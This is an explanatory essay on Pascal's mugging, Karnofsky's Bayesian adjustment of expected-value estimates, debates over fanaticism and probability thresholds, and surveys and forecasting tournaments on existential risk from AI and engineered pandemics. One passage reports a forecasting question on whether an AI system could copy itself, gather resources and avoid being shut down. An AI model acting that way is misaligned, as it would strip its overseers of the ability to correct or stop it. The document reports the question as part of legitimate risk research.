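Some effective altruists replied that he was conceding too much. They accepted that AI had progressed much faster than sceptics expected, but said this didn't show that AI would end humanity or that work on AI safety had helped. They added that films had already made people familiar with dangerous machines, and that companies that wanted to sell reliable products might have studied how their models worked without the movement's encouragement. Defenders answered that effective altruists had staffed new government institutes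 and organisations that test AI models, often for lower pay. They argued that starting earlier was useful even if others would eventually have done the same work.

The blogger henryaj argues in *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI* that people who believed early that AI would be powerful also helped make it powerful. Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, both early effective altruists, helped invent a training method in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to give answers they prefer. They meant it as a safety measure, but it also turned language models into useful products. Other effective altruists helped discover that models improve predictably as they get larger, which gave companies the confidence to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training them. At OpenAI, Amodei pushed to use all ten thousand chips in a new supercomputer on one language model, when many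 colleagues doubted it would work.

As henryaj admits, nobody knows whether other people would have built these systems just as quickly. But Amodei himself had warned in 2011 that clumsy attempts to prevent an AI disaster might cause one.

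## Whether tiny probabilities of vast losses should guide giving

Many of the Singularity Institute's supporters agreed with Karnofsky that its staff had unrealistic plans and overestimated their own abilities, but thought he should support it anyway. They argued that preventing extinction mattered so much that even an infinitesimal chance of success would make the Institute the best charity. In his 2016 essay for Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky recalled that for some time he saw this argument as his main disagreement with them.

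If 10^52 future lives are at stake, even one chance in 10^40 of saving them is worth a trillion lives. Matthews heard this kind of arithmetic in 2015. But the argument would work just as well for a rival charity with the opposite plan. Karnofsky called the argument a form of Pascal's mugging in his 2012 post about the Institute.

### The mugger's offer

The name comes from Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), in which a stranger in the street asks for five dollars and says that if he doesn't get it, he will use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows are mathematical notation for very large numbers. 3↑3 is 27, and 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power of 27, or about 7.6 trillion. 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of about 7.6 trillion threes, each one the exponent of the three below it, and 3↑↑↑↑3 is larger still.

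The stranger is almost certainly lying, but someone who maximises expected value can refuse on those grounds only if the chance that he is telling the truth is smaller than about one in 3↑↑↑↑3. Yudkowsky imagined a probability written as a decimal point, as many zeros as the Bible has letters, and then a 1. Multiplying 3↑↑↑↑3 by that probability would hardly reduce the number.

It is hard to justify a probability small enough to offset the number of threatened victims. Many people who think about evidence mathematically start from a version of Occam's razor that gives simpler hypotheses higher priors. In the usual version, each extra binary digit needed to describe a hypothesis halves its probability. If adding an arrow to the number in the stranger's threat takes ten more digits, the threat becomes about a thousand times less likely, but the number of victims can rise from 7.6 trillion to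 a number nobody could write out. Yudkowsky returned to the puzzle in *Pascal's Muggle* (2013) and found that even a prior that looks very strict can have this problem, because the size of a situation can easily grow much faster than the complexity of describing it.

Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century mathematician, had argued that people should bet on God's existence because the reward would be infinite. Yudkowsky thought this argument was easy to answer, because for every god who might reward belief there could be another who rewards disbelief, and the infinite rewards cancel. Finite threats, however, cancel only if they balance exactly. The stranger might instead kill the people if he gets the money, but if that is even slightly less likely than what he said, the difference in probability times 3↑↑↑↑3 is still enormous.

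Bostrom made Pascal the victim in a short 2009 dialogue, also called "Pascal's Mugging". A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks for Pascal's wallet and promises to bring back more money the next day. Pascal doesn't believe him, so the mugger asks how likely Pascal thinks repayment is and raises the offer to match. Eventually the mugger claims to have magical powers. Pascal puts the chance of that at one in a quadrillion, so the mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life. By Pascal's own figures, he can expect to gain 1,000 happy days, so he hands over the wallet.

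Neither Bostrom nor Yudkowsky meant this as advice. Yudkowsky wrote that he would "sooner question my grasp of 'rationality'" than pay, but he worried that he couldn't say which rule of reasoning justified refusing. A machine that strictly maximised expected value would lack the human instinct to dismiss the stranger, so the threat could override everything else in its calculations. Yudkowsky had discussed the problem with three colleagues in 2006 and still had no solution he was happy with.

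A commenter on LessWrong later pointed out that paying the mugger is a poor investment even for someone who takes vast payoffs seriously, because if such payoffs are possible, the money is more likely to produce one when spent on something with evidence behind it. Another noted that a person who pays the first mugger has nothing left for a second who can prove his powers. These are good reasons not to give the mugger five dollars, but they don't settle whether a donor should put everything into the least implausible route to a vast payoff. The Institute's supporters had been telling Karnofsky something close to that.

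### Karnofsky's adjustment

Karnofsky proposed an answer in GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011). He accepted expected value as a goal but objected to treating a rough guess at how much good a charity does as its expected value. Suppose someone can save a drowning child by ruining a $1,000 suit, but guesses wildly that $1,000 for medical research would save two lives. Under that method, they should let the child drown and donate the money.

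He used reviews to explain the mistake. A restaurant with an average of 4.75 stars from 200 reviews is probably better than one with 5 stars from three reviews. BeerAdvocate, a site that ranks beers, allowed for this by giving every beer ten imaginary reviews at the site's average of 3.66. Under that formula, a beer with three perfect reviews scores 3.97, while one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 scores 4.70. The imaginary reviews act as a prior, which keeps a beer's score near the site's average when it has only a few real reviews but has little effect when it has a few hundred.

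Charities have no reviews to count, so Karnofsky asked Dario Amodei to work out the equivalent for estimates of cost-effectiveness. They assumed that the true values of different actions follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, and that the errors in an estimate follow another. The spread of each curve is its standard deviation, and the square of that is its variance. The adjusted estimate is then an average of the prior and the estimate, with each weighted by the inverse of its variance:

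adjusted estimate = (prior mean ÷ prior variance + estimate ÷ error variance) ÷ (1 ÷ prior variance + 1 ÷ error variance)

The formula follows from Bayes's rule. Take a prior with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and an estimate *X* whose error has a standard deviation of *s*. The probability of any true value *v*, once the estimate is in, is proportional to the prior probability of *v* multiplied by the chance of getting the estimate *X* if *v* is true:

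e^(−*v*²/2) × e^(−(*X* − *v*)²/2*s*²)

The product of two bell curves is another bell curve, and its mean is at its peak. The peak is where *v*² + (*X* − *v*)²/*s*² is smallest. Setting the slope to zero gives *v* = (*X* − *v*)/*s*², so *v* = *X* ÷ (*s*² + 1).

| Estimate | Standard deviation of its error | Adjusted estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 5 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.099 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 9.9 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.001 |

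In Karnofsky's version of the mugging, the error is as large as the estimate, so the true value could easily be zero or twice the estimate. The formula becomes *X* ÷ (*X*² + 1). An estimate of 10 with an error of 10 shrinks to 10/101, or about 0.099. An estimate of 1,000 with an error of 1,000 shrinks to 1,000/1,000,001, or about 0.001, so the claim that is 100 times larger counts for about a hundredth as much.

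A large estimate can still have a high adjusted value if its error doesn't grow with it. In the table, an estimate of 1,000 with an error of 10 has an adjusted value of 9.9. More evidence can also raise the adjusted value. If 100 independent investigations each gave an estimate of 10 with an error of 10, their average would have an error of 1, and the adjusted value would rise from 0.099 to 5. Karnofsky therefore gave more weight to conclusions that several unrelated lines of evidence supported.

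The adjustment is much harsher than the one people usually make. A cautious donor who is told that a gift would do a million units of good might allow a 99.99 per cent chance that the claim is nonsense, which still leaves an expected value of 100 units. Karnofsky's formula leaves a millionth of a unit. But he trusted the formula less than the intuitions behind it, and said he would probably go on objecting to the cruder method even if his mathematics turned out to be flawed.

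### What the prior has already decided

In the comments, Ord agreed with the general idea. Someone who scores 150 on one IQ test will probably score lower on a second, and he said Giving What We Can already adjusted its estimates informally in the same way. But he didn't think a normal or log-normal distribution was right for the mugger's case. The choice of distribution matters because a normal distribution gives almost no probability to values far from its mean.

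*Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity* (2013), a long reply on LessWrong, focused on how little probability Karnofsky's prior gives to very large values. Under that prior, a true value of 10 is about 10^22 times less likely than a true value of 0. The reply illustrates this with a magic coin that always lands heads if a vast future is real and people can protect it, and is otherwise fair. Most people would start to change their minds after a few dozen heads in a row. Someone with Karnofsky's prior would need about 72 before a value of 10 seemed as likely as a value of 0, and about 720,000 before a value of 1,000 did. They could dismiss Pascal's mugger only because the prior practically rules out his claim before he makes it.

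Carl Shulman, a researcher whose reasoning Karnofsky later praised, objected that such a prior would also have been wrong about the past. Vaccinating people in poor countries can save lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical spending on saving lives in rich ones, a gap that a normal prior would treat as nearly impossible. He also argued that the prior leads to an absurd conclusion. If humanity has a reasonable chance of a long future, then some work to protect it, such as tracking asteroids, does an immense amount of good. The prior rules out any charity doing that much good, so it implies that humanity has no reasonable chance of a long future.

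Under a prior with fatter tails, extreme values are rare but not nearly impossible. Suppose one charity in 1,000 saves at least 1,000 lives per million dollars, and one in a million saves at least 100,000. A claim that a charity reaches the higher figure is 1,000 times less likely to be true than a claim that it reaches the lower one, but 100 times as valuable if true, so a donor needs evidence about ten times as strong to give it equal weight. That standard is demanding, but research can meet it. If one charity in 50,000 saved at least 100,000 lives, the larger claim would be only 50 times less likely, and on equal evidence it would count for more.

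Fatter tails therefore also bring back the problem of Pascal's mugging. If probabilities always fall more slowly than claims grow, the most extravagant claim has the highest expected value. Karnofsky thought the crucial question was whether a prior allowed this, and that any prior that did would have strange and troubling consequences. He also said that his critics had found flaws in his model without offering a better one that led to different conclusions.

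The choice of prior matters even for ordinary health charities. David Barry, a commenter on GiveWell's blog, started from an estimate that treating schistosomiasis, a disease caused by parasitic worms, saves a life for about $100. He assumed that this figure described one of the best 5 per cent of such charities and calculated what a typical one would spend to save a life. The answer was about $4,500 if cost-effectiveness varied as widely as he thought GiveWell believed, and about $260 if it varied as little as he thought Giving What We Can believed.

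Karnofsky answered the 2013 reply by saying that a tiny prior needn't stop anyone from changing their mind. If someone picks a whole number at random between 1 and 10^100 and reads it out, the listener believes it at once, despite having given that number almost no chance beforehand. That is reasonable because a liar would have no reason to choose that particular number. But the mugger has a strong reason to name a huge number, so hearing him do so is very weak evidence that he is telling the truth.

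He also argued that his prior was about how much better one action is than another, which makes extreme values less plausible. If everyday good works also help humanity survive a little, as he had said in 2010, then research on extinction can't be 10^30 times as good. The 2013 reply had estimated one such effect. If a poor country of 100 million people brought forward the settlement of space by a month, saving one of its citizens would bring it forward by about 25 milliseconds. That is far less valuable than even a slight reduction in the risk of extinction, though the estimate leaves out other ways in which helping people might make the world safer.

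By then the two sides agreed on the practical point. Karnofsky wrote that he had never thought his adjustment ruled out charities working on existential risk. It ruled out a charity that relied on the size of the stakes instead of a strong case for its own effectiveness.

### Who argued from tiny probabilities?

The Institute's leaders didn't use the argument that had bothered Karnofsky. He acknowledged this in 2012, citing comments by Yudkowsky and by Michael Vassar, the Institute's former president. Muehlhauser replied that the Institute argued its chance of a large impact was *not* tiny. When Karnofsky wrote in 2013 that many LessWrong readers still accepted arguments of this kind, Yudkowsky, who had coined the term "Pascal's mugging" for what he thought was a fallacy, asked who these people were.

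Yudkowsky gave two reasons why people worried about extinction should avoid arguments based on tiny probabilities of vast losses. He thought some projects had at least a medium chance of success, and that any of these would be a better use of money than a long shot. He also argued that once someone says the probability can be as small as you like, facts no longer affect the conclusion. He said he wouldn't take on a long-term project with a one in 2,000 chance of success.

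Anna Salamon, who worked at the Institute, gave an example of the kind of case he preferred. In a talk, she estimated an 80 per cent chance that people would eventually build advanced AI, an 80 per cent chance that it would kill everyone without safeguards, a 40 per cent chance that people would manage to build the safeguards, and a 30 per cent chance that current work would be the reason. The product is about 8 per cent, which is too high for the argument to count as a Pascal's mugging. But the result depends heavily on the last figure, and a LessWrong reader objected that a donor would need to be 30 per cent sure that humanity would live with the Institute's help and die without it.

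Some donors did make this argument. GiveWell reported in 2011 that it had met "numerous people" who said "any imaginable probability of success" was enough to justify giving, and Matthews heard much the same four years later. It isn't clear how many donors believed it and how many only used it to win arguments quickly.

In 2016 Karnofsky wrote that key staff at MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute made little or no use of arguments from tiny probabilities of vast losses, much as Alexander had said the year before. They expected to give positive reasons to think the scenarios they worried about were fairly likely, though "fairly likely" sometimes meant only "at least 1%" or "at least 10%". He gave his January 2014 conversation with Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser as one reason for the change.

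### The chance of disaster and the chance of preventing it

A 10 per cent chance of disaster doesn't give a donor a 10 per cent chance of preventing it. Suppose that AI has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone this century, and that $1 billion of research would lower this to 9 per cent. Someone who gives $1,000 pays for a millionth of the research. If every dollar helps equally, the donation lowers the chance of disaster by:

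1/100 × 1/1,000,000 = 1/100,000,000

If a $1,000 donation lowers the chance of human extinction by one in 100 million, then with seven billion people alive it saves an expected 70 lives, or about one for every $14. The risk can therefore be far too large to ignore even though the donor will almost certainly make no difference.

Yudkowsky thought the tiny final figure was not a problem, because any large project that either succeeds or fails leaves each contributor with a very small chance of deciding the outcome. He would have called the argument Pascal's wager only if the *whole* project had a tiny chance of success and its supporters used the size of the stakes to end the discussion.

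Asteroids show that he was right about this. An impact like the one that killed the dinosaurs happens about once in 100 million years, so the chance is about one in a million per century. According to the 2013 reply to Karnofsky, the searches that ruled out an imminent impact cost roughly $100 million. A donor who paid $1,000 of that would have had about a one in 100 billion chance of making the difference. Counting only people alive today, such searches save an expected life for roughly $10,000, compared with about $1,000 for the best aid charities by the figures of the time. The probability is a thousand times smaller than in the AI example, but this is not a case of Pascal's mugging, because the estimated chance of an impact is based on physical evidence and astronomers know how to look for asteroids.

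The AI example is weaker because its most important number, the fall from 10 per cent to 9, is invented. A strong argument that AI is dangerous does little to show that $1 billion of research would make it safer. The research might also do harm. If it had a 3 per cent chance of preventing a disaster and a 2 per cent chance of causing one, the net benefit would be one percentage point, and a small error in either figure could turn it into a loss. Shulman suggested representing this uncertainty with separate guesses about whether a charity helps or harms and by how much.

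Most of the historical disagreement was about numbers like these. Karnofsky and the Institute's leaders both rejected the mugger's argument, and in 2012 he doubted that the Institute could reduce the risk at all. Philosophers have since asked what a donor should do when the probability really is tiny and the numbers are sound.

### The devil's tickets

Beckstead and the philosopher Teruji Thomas showed how hard that question is in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, which they first circulated in 2021. In their story, God gives a dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years but works only 99.9 per cent of the time. That seems a good trade. He then offers 100 years, with the chance of success reduced by another tenth of a per cent, and keeps going. After 50,000 trades the person holds a ticket for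 10^50,000 happy years that has less than a one in 10^21 chance of working, and dies that night.

Each trade multiplied the expected number of years by 9.99, so someone who maximises expected years should have made them all. Beckstead and Thomas call theories with this result "reckless", because anyone following them would give up any sure benefit for a chance, however tiny, of a large enough one.

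Someone who won't keep accepting longer odds for larger rewards must at some point turn down a reward ten times as large to avoid a very slight increase in risk. Beckstead and Thomas call this "timid". It has odd results when lives are at stake, though it may sound like common sense. One way to be timid is to put a ceiling on value. If *n* people living good lives are worth 1 − 1/*n*², then ten people are worth 0.99, and no population can be worth more than 1. A 90 per cent chance of a world with billions of happy people is then worth only about 0.9, less than a certainty of ten. A curve that flattened out much later would avoid this particular result but give a similar one with larger numbers.

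The remaining view is that each ticket is better than the one before, but the last is still worse than the first. This view rejects the principle that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C. People who reject it may have no best choice, because every option is worse than some other option.

### Wilkinson's defence

In 2022, the philosopher Hayden Wilkinson's *In Defense of Fanaticism* argued for recklessness, which he called fanaticism. His example is a donor with $2,000 who can either save one person from malaria for certain or fund research into computing with positronium, an exotic form of matter that may be common in the very distant future. The research will probably achieve nothing, but it has a tiny chance of allowing happy minds to exist for an immensely long time. Someone who follows expected value must prefer the research if the possible benefit is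 large enough.

Wilkinson agreed that fanaticism is hard to believe but argued that every way of avoiding it is worse. Someone who sets a ceiling on value, for instance, needs to know how close the universe already is to that ceiling. If the ancient Egyptians had wonderful lives, saving people today adds less value, so a donor might need to learn about ancient Egypt before choosing a charity. Beckstead had similarly said in his thesis that the existence of a happy civilisation long ago shouldn't affect whether people protect the Earth from asteroids. Wilkinson also showed that people who reject fanaticism can rank one option above another while knowing that they would reverse the ranking if they learned more about some remote place and time, whatever they learned.

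These arguments are a good reason not to reject expected value just because it sometimes favours long shots, but they don't solve the problem that troubled Yudkowsky. Imagine a series of possible outcomes in which each is half as likely as the last but three times as valuable. Each adds more to the expected value than the one before, so the total has no limit. If every choice has some chance of leading to such a series, every choice has unlimited expected value and the donor can't compare them. Peter de Blanc, a colleague who had discussed the mugging with Yudkowsky, proved in 2007 that something like this happens to a broad class of agents that set no limit on value and rule nothing out. Wilkinson's donor can choose between malaria nets and positronium only because the example uses finite numbers.

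### Ignoring very small probabilities

A more popular answer is to treat very small probabilities as zero. In the eighteenth century the naturalist Buffon suggested ignoring any probability below one in 10,000. He took this to be about the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die in the next day, which such men don't worry about. The philosopher Bradley Monton defended the idea in 2019, though his own threshold was much lower, at about one in two quadrillion.

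What gets ruled out depends on the threshold. Buffon's would rule out the $1,000 donation to AI research and the one to the asteroid search. Monton's would allow both, but would rule out the chance of one in a hundred million billion that Matthews mentioned in 2015. It would also let the victims of both muggers ignore them, if they thought the muggers' claims unlikely enough. Nobody has found a principled reason to set the threshold in any particular place, and wherever it is, a probability just above it counts in full while one just below it counts for nothing. In the devil's game, someone with a threshold refuses the trade that crosses it, so using a threshold is another form of timidity.

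Whether a risk falls below a threshold for being ignored can also depend on how people describe it. A flood with a one in 1,000 chance of happening this year has a much smaller chance of starting in any particular second, so someone who considered each second separately could ignore the flood altogether. The sensible reply is to add the chances for all the seconds together, but then a defender of thresholds needs a rule for which chances to add.

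Small risks that people take repeatedly raise the same question. Suppose a driver who doesn't wear a seat belt has a one in five million chance of dying on each journey. A driver who ignored any risk below one in a million would never wear one, and over 50,000 journeys would run a 1 per cent risk of death. Most people would say that the driver should consider all the journeys together. Donors can consider their donations together too. If a million people each give $1,000 to the research in the earlier example, each has a one in 100 million chance of preventing a disaster, and together they lower its probability from 10 per cent to 9 per cent.

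## How probable the disasters were thought to be

Few people who worked on AI or pathogens thought the chance of disaster was close to one in a million. Tallinn told Karnofsky in 2011 that he put his own chance of dying in an AI disaster at a double-digit percentage, while Karnofsky thought in 2014 that advanced AI was overwhelmingly likely to turn out well. Neither man could calculate the probability from past cases, because humanity has never gone extinct. People's estimates were guesses, which they usually tried to improve by asking more people.

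### A questionnaire in Oxford

The Future of Humanity Institute held a conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford in July 2008, where its researchers handed out an informal questionnaire. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reported the median answers, some of which are below.

| Cause of death before 2100 | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
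|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Worst engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Worst natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |

The median for extinction from any cause was 19 per cent.

The respondents thought a natural pandemic was by far the most likely of these to kill a million people, and AI the least likely. They still ranked AI near the top for extinction, apparently because they assumed that a machine able to kill a billion people would go on to kill everyone. Dividing their median probability of extinction by their median probability of a billion deaths suggests, roughly, that they thought an engineered pandemic that killed a billion people would have about a 20% chance of causing extinction, and a natural one about 1%. Their ranking therefore depended mostly on how likely they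 thought a disaster that killed a billion people was to kill everyone, which was the question with the least evidence.

Sandberg and Bostrom told readers to treat the results with caution. They had left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero. They also expected several biases to have affected the results. For example, people tend to give a higher total when they see the possible causes listed separately, and to overestimate dangers that come easily to mind. Their report plots each answer as a grey dot but doesn't say how many people replied.

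The estimates also depend on who attended the conference. The programme of the Global Catastrophic Risks Conference (2008) shows that Bostrom opened the main sessions and that Yudkowsky spoke that morning on "Rationally Considering the End of the World". Most of the respondents were academics, but they had chosen to spend several days hearing about catastrophes. More recently, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reported the views of an audience at Harvard before a public event on the risk from AI. Their mean estimate of the probability that AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power was about 50 per cent. AI researchers who answered a very similar question in 2023 gave a mean of 16 per cent. The wording differed slightly and AI had advanced in between, but much of the gap probably comes from who attends such events.

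### Ord's one in six

In a 2019 talk about his book *The Precipice*, Ord put the risk of existential catastrophe from all natural causes together at about one in 10,000 per century. He judged existing man-made dangers about 30 times as likely to cause one, and emerging dangers about 50 times as likely again, or roughly one in six. In the book, he put the risk from AI at about one in ten and from engineered pandemics at about one in 30.

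The estimate of extinction risk from natural causes comes from the fossil record. Our species is about 200,000 years old, so it has survived about 2,000 centuries. In a simplified calculation, if natural causes had a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone each century, the chance of surviving that long would be about one in 500 million. If the risk were one in 10,000 per century, the chance of surviving would be 82 per cent.

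There is no such record for AI or engineered pathogens, so Ord could rank them much higher, but he also couldn't calculate their risk in the same way. When the interviewer asked how he had reached one in six, he said the figure came largely from his beliefs about engineered pandemics, AI and unknown dangers, and was hard to explain briefly. He didn't expect all his readers to reach the same probabilities from the evidence in the book.

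His ranking of the risks is more likely to be right than his numbers. Even if he overestimated the risk from AI a hundredfold, the actual risk would still be ten times his estimate for all natural causes. But his figures aren't independent support for the 2008 survey, because he worked at the same institute as Sandberg and Bostrom and knew the same arguments.

Ord didn't think everyone should work on the most probable disaster, since some problems are easier to make progress on than others. He gave the book's advances and royalties to organisations that protect the long-term future, but still donated from his own income to global health.

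### Experts and superforecasters

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament to find out whether "superforecasters", people who had done unusually well at predicting events over short periods, would agree with experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and disease. The two groups had 169 participants in all, according to the institute's announcement of the results.

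They made their forecasts between June and October, first alone and then in teams, and wrote down their reasons. Because nobody could collect a prize for correctly predicting human extinction, the institute designed the contest to encourage both good forecasts and explanations that helped other people forecast more accurately.

The table shows the median forecasts beside the older estimates. Ord's column covers any existential catastrophe over the coming century, while the others cover only extinction by 2100.

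| Cause | 2008 conference | Ord | Experts, 2022 | Superforecasters, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 5% | 10% | 3% | 0.38% |
| Engineered pathogen | 2% | 3% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Nuclear war | 1% | 0.1% | 0.55% | 0.07% |
| Any cause | 19% | 17% | 6% | 1% |

The experts gave every danger in the table a higher probability than the superforecasters did. The gap in percentage points was widest for AI, but the experts' figure for engineered pathogens was 100 times the superforecasters'. The experts' total was still only about a third of the total from the Oxford conference.

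Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side materially moved the other in four months of discussion, despite incentives to share their best arguments. Karger and colleagues suggest that people may look for evidence that confirms their views when they run little risk of being embarrassed by events. That may be right, but four months is also a short time to give up a view of how the world works, and Karnofsky took several years to give up his.

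### What kept them apart

The institute then brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. The worried group, all experts, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 per cent. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 per cent. Both groups had to find questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would most change their minds.

This was hard because a sceptic, to move from 0.12 per cent to 20 per cent, would need to see something about 200 times as likely to happen in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't. One of the best questions the group found was whether METR, or a similar organisation, would conclude that an AI system could copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to narrow the 20-point gap by only about one percentage point.

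The sceptics and the worried group disagreed much less about the distant future. The sceptics gave a 30 per cent chance, and the worried group 40 per cent, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. The sceptics expected change to come more slowly, and they put more weight on how rarely anything so drastic happens. Karnofsky and the Singularity Institute had disagreed in a similar way.

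### How the forecasters have done so far

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers, and the forecasters had badly underestimated AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

| What AI systems achieved | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
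| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Multiplying the probabilities in each column makes the four results together about 65 times as likely on the experts' forecasts as on the superforecasters'. The real ratio is smaller, because multiplying treats the results as independent and the same advances help with all four. It is still good evidence that the experts had a better idea of how fast AI was moving.

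But over all 38 questions, the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate. Both expected clean hydrogen to become cheaper than it did, and the experts' forecasts were further off. Individual forecasters in both groups also did no better than a simple rule predicting no change, partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. That rule would be useless for judging the risk of extinction, because it would appear accurate until an extinction happened.

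People who did well on the short-term questions were neither more nor less worried about extinction than people who did badly. There is also little evidence from elsewhere that skill at predicting next year helps with predicting 2100. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk*, a post by someone who would have liked to adopt such forecasts, cites a literature review in which Muehlhauser found no good data on the question.

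A forecast of extinction from AI also depends on both whether very capable AI will arrive and what it will do if it does. Suppose a superforecaster had given a 38 per cent chance of such an AI this century and a 1 per cent chance that it would kill everyone if it arrived. Their forecast of extinction would be 0.38 per cent. If recent progress persuaded them that the AI was certain to arrive, that forecast would rise only to 1 per cent, still a third of the experts' figure. The benchmark results provide much evidence about whether very capable AI will arrive, but very little about what it will do.

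The institute asked its newer panel about the two separately. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 2 per cent chance that an AI-related catastrophe would kill more than a tenth of the world's people within a five-year period before 2100, if AI progressed slowly up to 2030. The figure was 10 per cent if AI progressed rapidly. Optimists and pessimists both thought that faster progress left less time to adapt, but they disagreed about whether smaller disasters would frighten governments into acting in time to prevent one that large.

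The institute's 2025 study of how AI might raise the risk of man-made epidemics produced a similar surprise. Most of its experts thought that AI would not match a team of top virologists at solving laboratory problems until after 2030, but tests suggested that one model had done so by April 2025. That is a reason to expect the extra risk sooner than the experts did, though they were not forecasting extinction.

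### What AI researchers say

AI Impacts, a research project, has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences four times since 2016. It ran the latest survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, respondents gave a median chance of 10 per cent, and a mean of 18.3 per cent, that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The year before, the median was 5 per cent.

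The researchers' median estimate rose from 5 to 10 percent in a year, but the mean rose by only about two percentage points. People tend to answer such questions with round numbers, so a fairly small shift in opinion can double the median.

AI Impacts wrote to almost 20,000 addresses and analysed 1,580 replies. People at the leading AI companies were probably under-represented, because the survey took its names from conferences where those companies now publish less. Palisade Research has interviewed some of them, and SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about 50 per cent. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said at least 10 per cent, which he called absurdly high. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and says they aren't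 representative.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the survey. He told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*) that many of the questions reflected the views of people who already feared disaster, and that some required respondents to assume that machines would outperform humans at everything. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replied to critics in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings made the method seem less robust than it is.

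The survey's results partly support Dietterich's point that wording matters. AI Impacts asked researchers when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and their even-odds date was 2042. When the question was when machines could take over every occupation, the date was 2098. It is hard to see why the second should take 56 years longer. If wording can change a date that much, it could easily change 5 per cent into 10 per cent.

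Researchers also worried more about other things. In the same survey, 83 per cent thought that AI spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, against 46 per cent for a powerful AI with badly chosen goals. In a different study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main worry when asked an open-ended question. Researchers can take existential risk seriously and still worry more about other problems.

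Half of the AI researchers who answered in 2024 gave the disaster a chance of at least 10 per cent. This counts against Karnofsky's old guess that they had strong unwritten objections, though the surveys can't show that the true chance is 10 per cent.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

A very low estimate has a problem of its own. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that when experts calculate the chance of a disaster, they are really giving the chance *if their argument is sound*. The theory might be wrong, the model might leave something out, or someone might have made a mistake in the arithmetic. The full calculation is:

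chance of disaster = (chance the argument is sound × chance of disaster if it is) + (chance it is flawed × chance of disaster if it is)

They tested this on the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, which some people feared might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. The physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke about the collider at the 2008 conference where Sandberg and Bostrom handed out their questionnaire. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), he mentioned probabilities below 10^-40.

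Suppose there is a one in 10,000 chance that the physicists' argument contains a serious flaw, and that if it does, the chance of disaster is one in 1,000. Both numbers are invented and chosen to favor the physicists' argument. Their product is one in ten million, which is 10^33 times as large as 10^-40. With seven billion people alive, that is 700 expected deaths instead of practically none. The first term in the formula is then negligible, but a second safety argument that doesn't depend on the first could lower the risk estimate.

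The same reasoning affects low estimates far more than high ones. The superforecasters gave an engineered pathogen a 0.01 per cent chance of causing extinction, and the experts gave it 1 per cent. Suppose that each side allows a one in 20 chance that the other is right:

superforecasters: 0.95 × 0.01% + 0.05 × 1% = about 0.06%

experts: 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 0.01% = about 0.95%

The superforecasters' estimate increases sixfold, while the experts' hardly changes. Someone unsure whom to believe should therefore end up much closer to the worried side than they might by simply counting opinions.

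This reasoning can go too far, because it would apply equally to someone who predicts that the world will end next week, if we gave them a one in 20 chance of being right. We need a reason to give them that chance, such as a good record or an argument that has survived criticism. Showing that an argument might be flawed also doesn't establish how likely disaster is if it is flawed.

### What a guess is good for

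These survey estimates are useful for checking whether a decision would change if the sceptics were right, but they are not precise enough for the difference between 3 per cent and 5 per cent to be meaningful.

If the superforecasters' estimate of a 0.38 per cent chance of extinction from AI by 2100 is right, the expected toll among eight billion people is about 30 million deaths, or roughly 390,000 a year between 2022 and 2100. Malaria kills around 600,000 people a year. Even on that estimate, and without counting anyone not yet born, AI would be one of the world's serious problems. Whether to fund work on it would depend on whether the work could help, which Karnofsky doubted in 2012.

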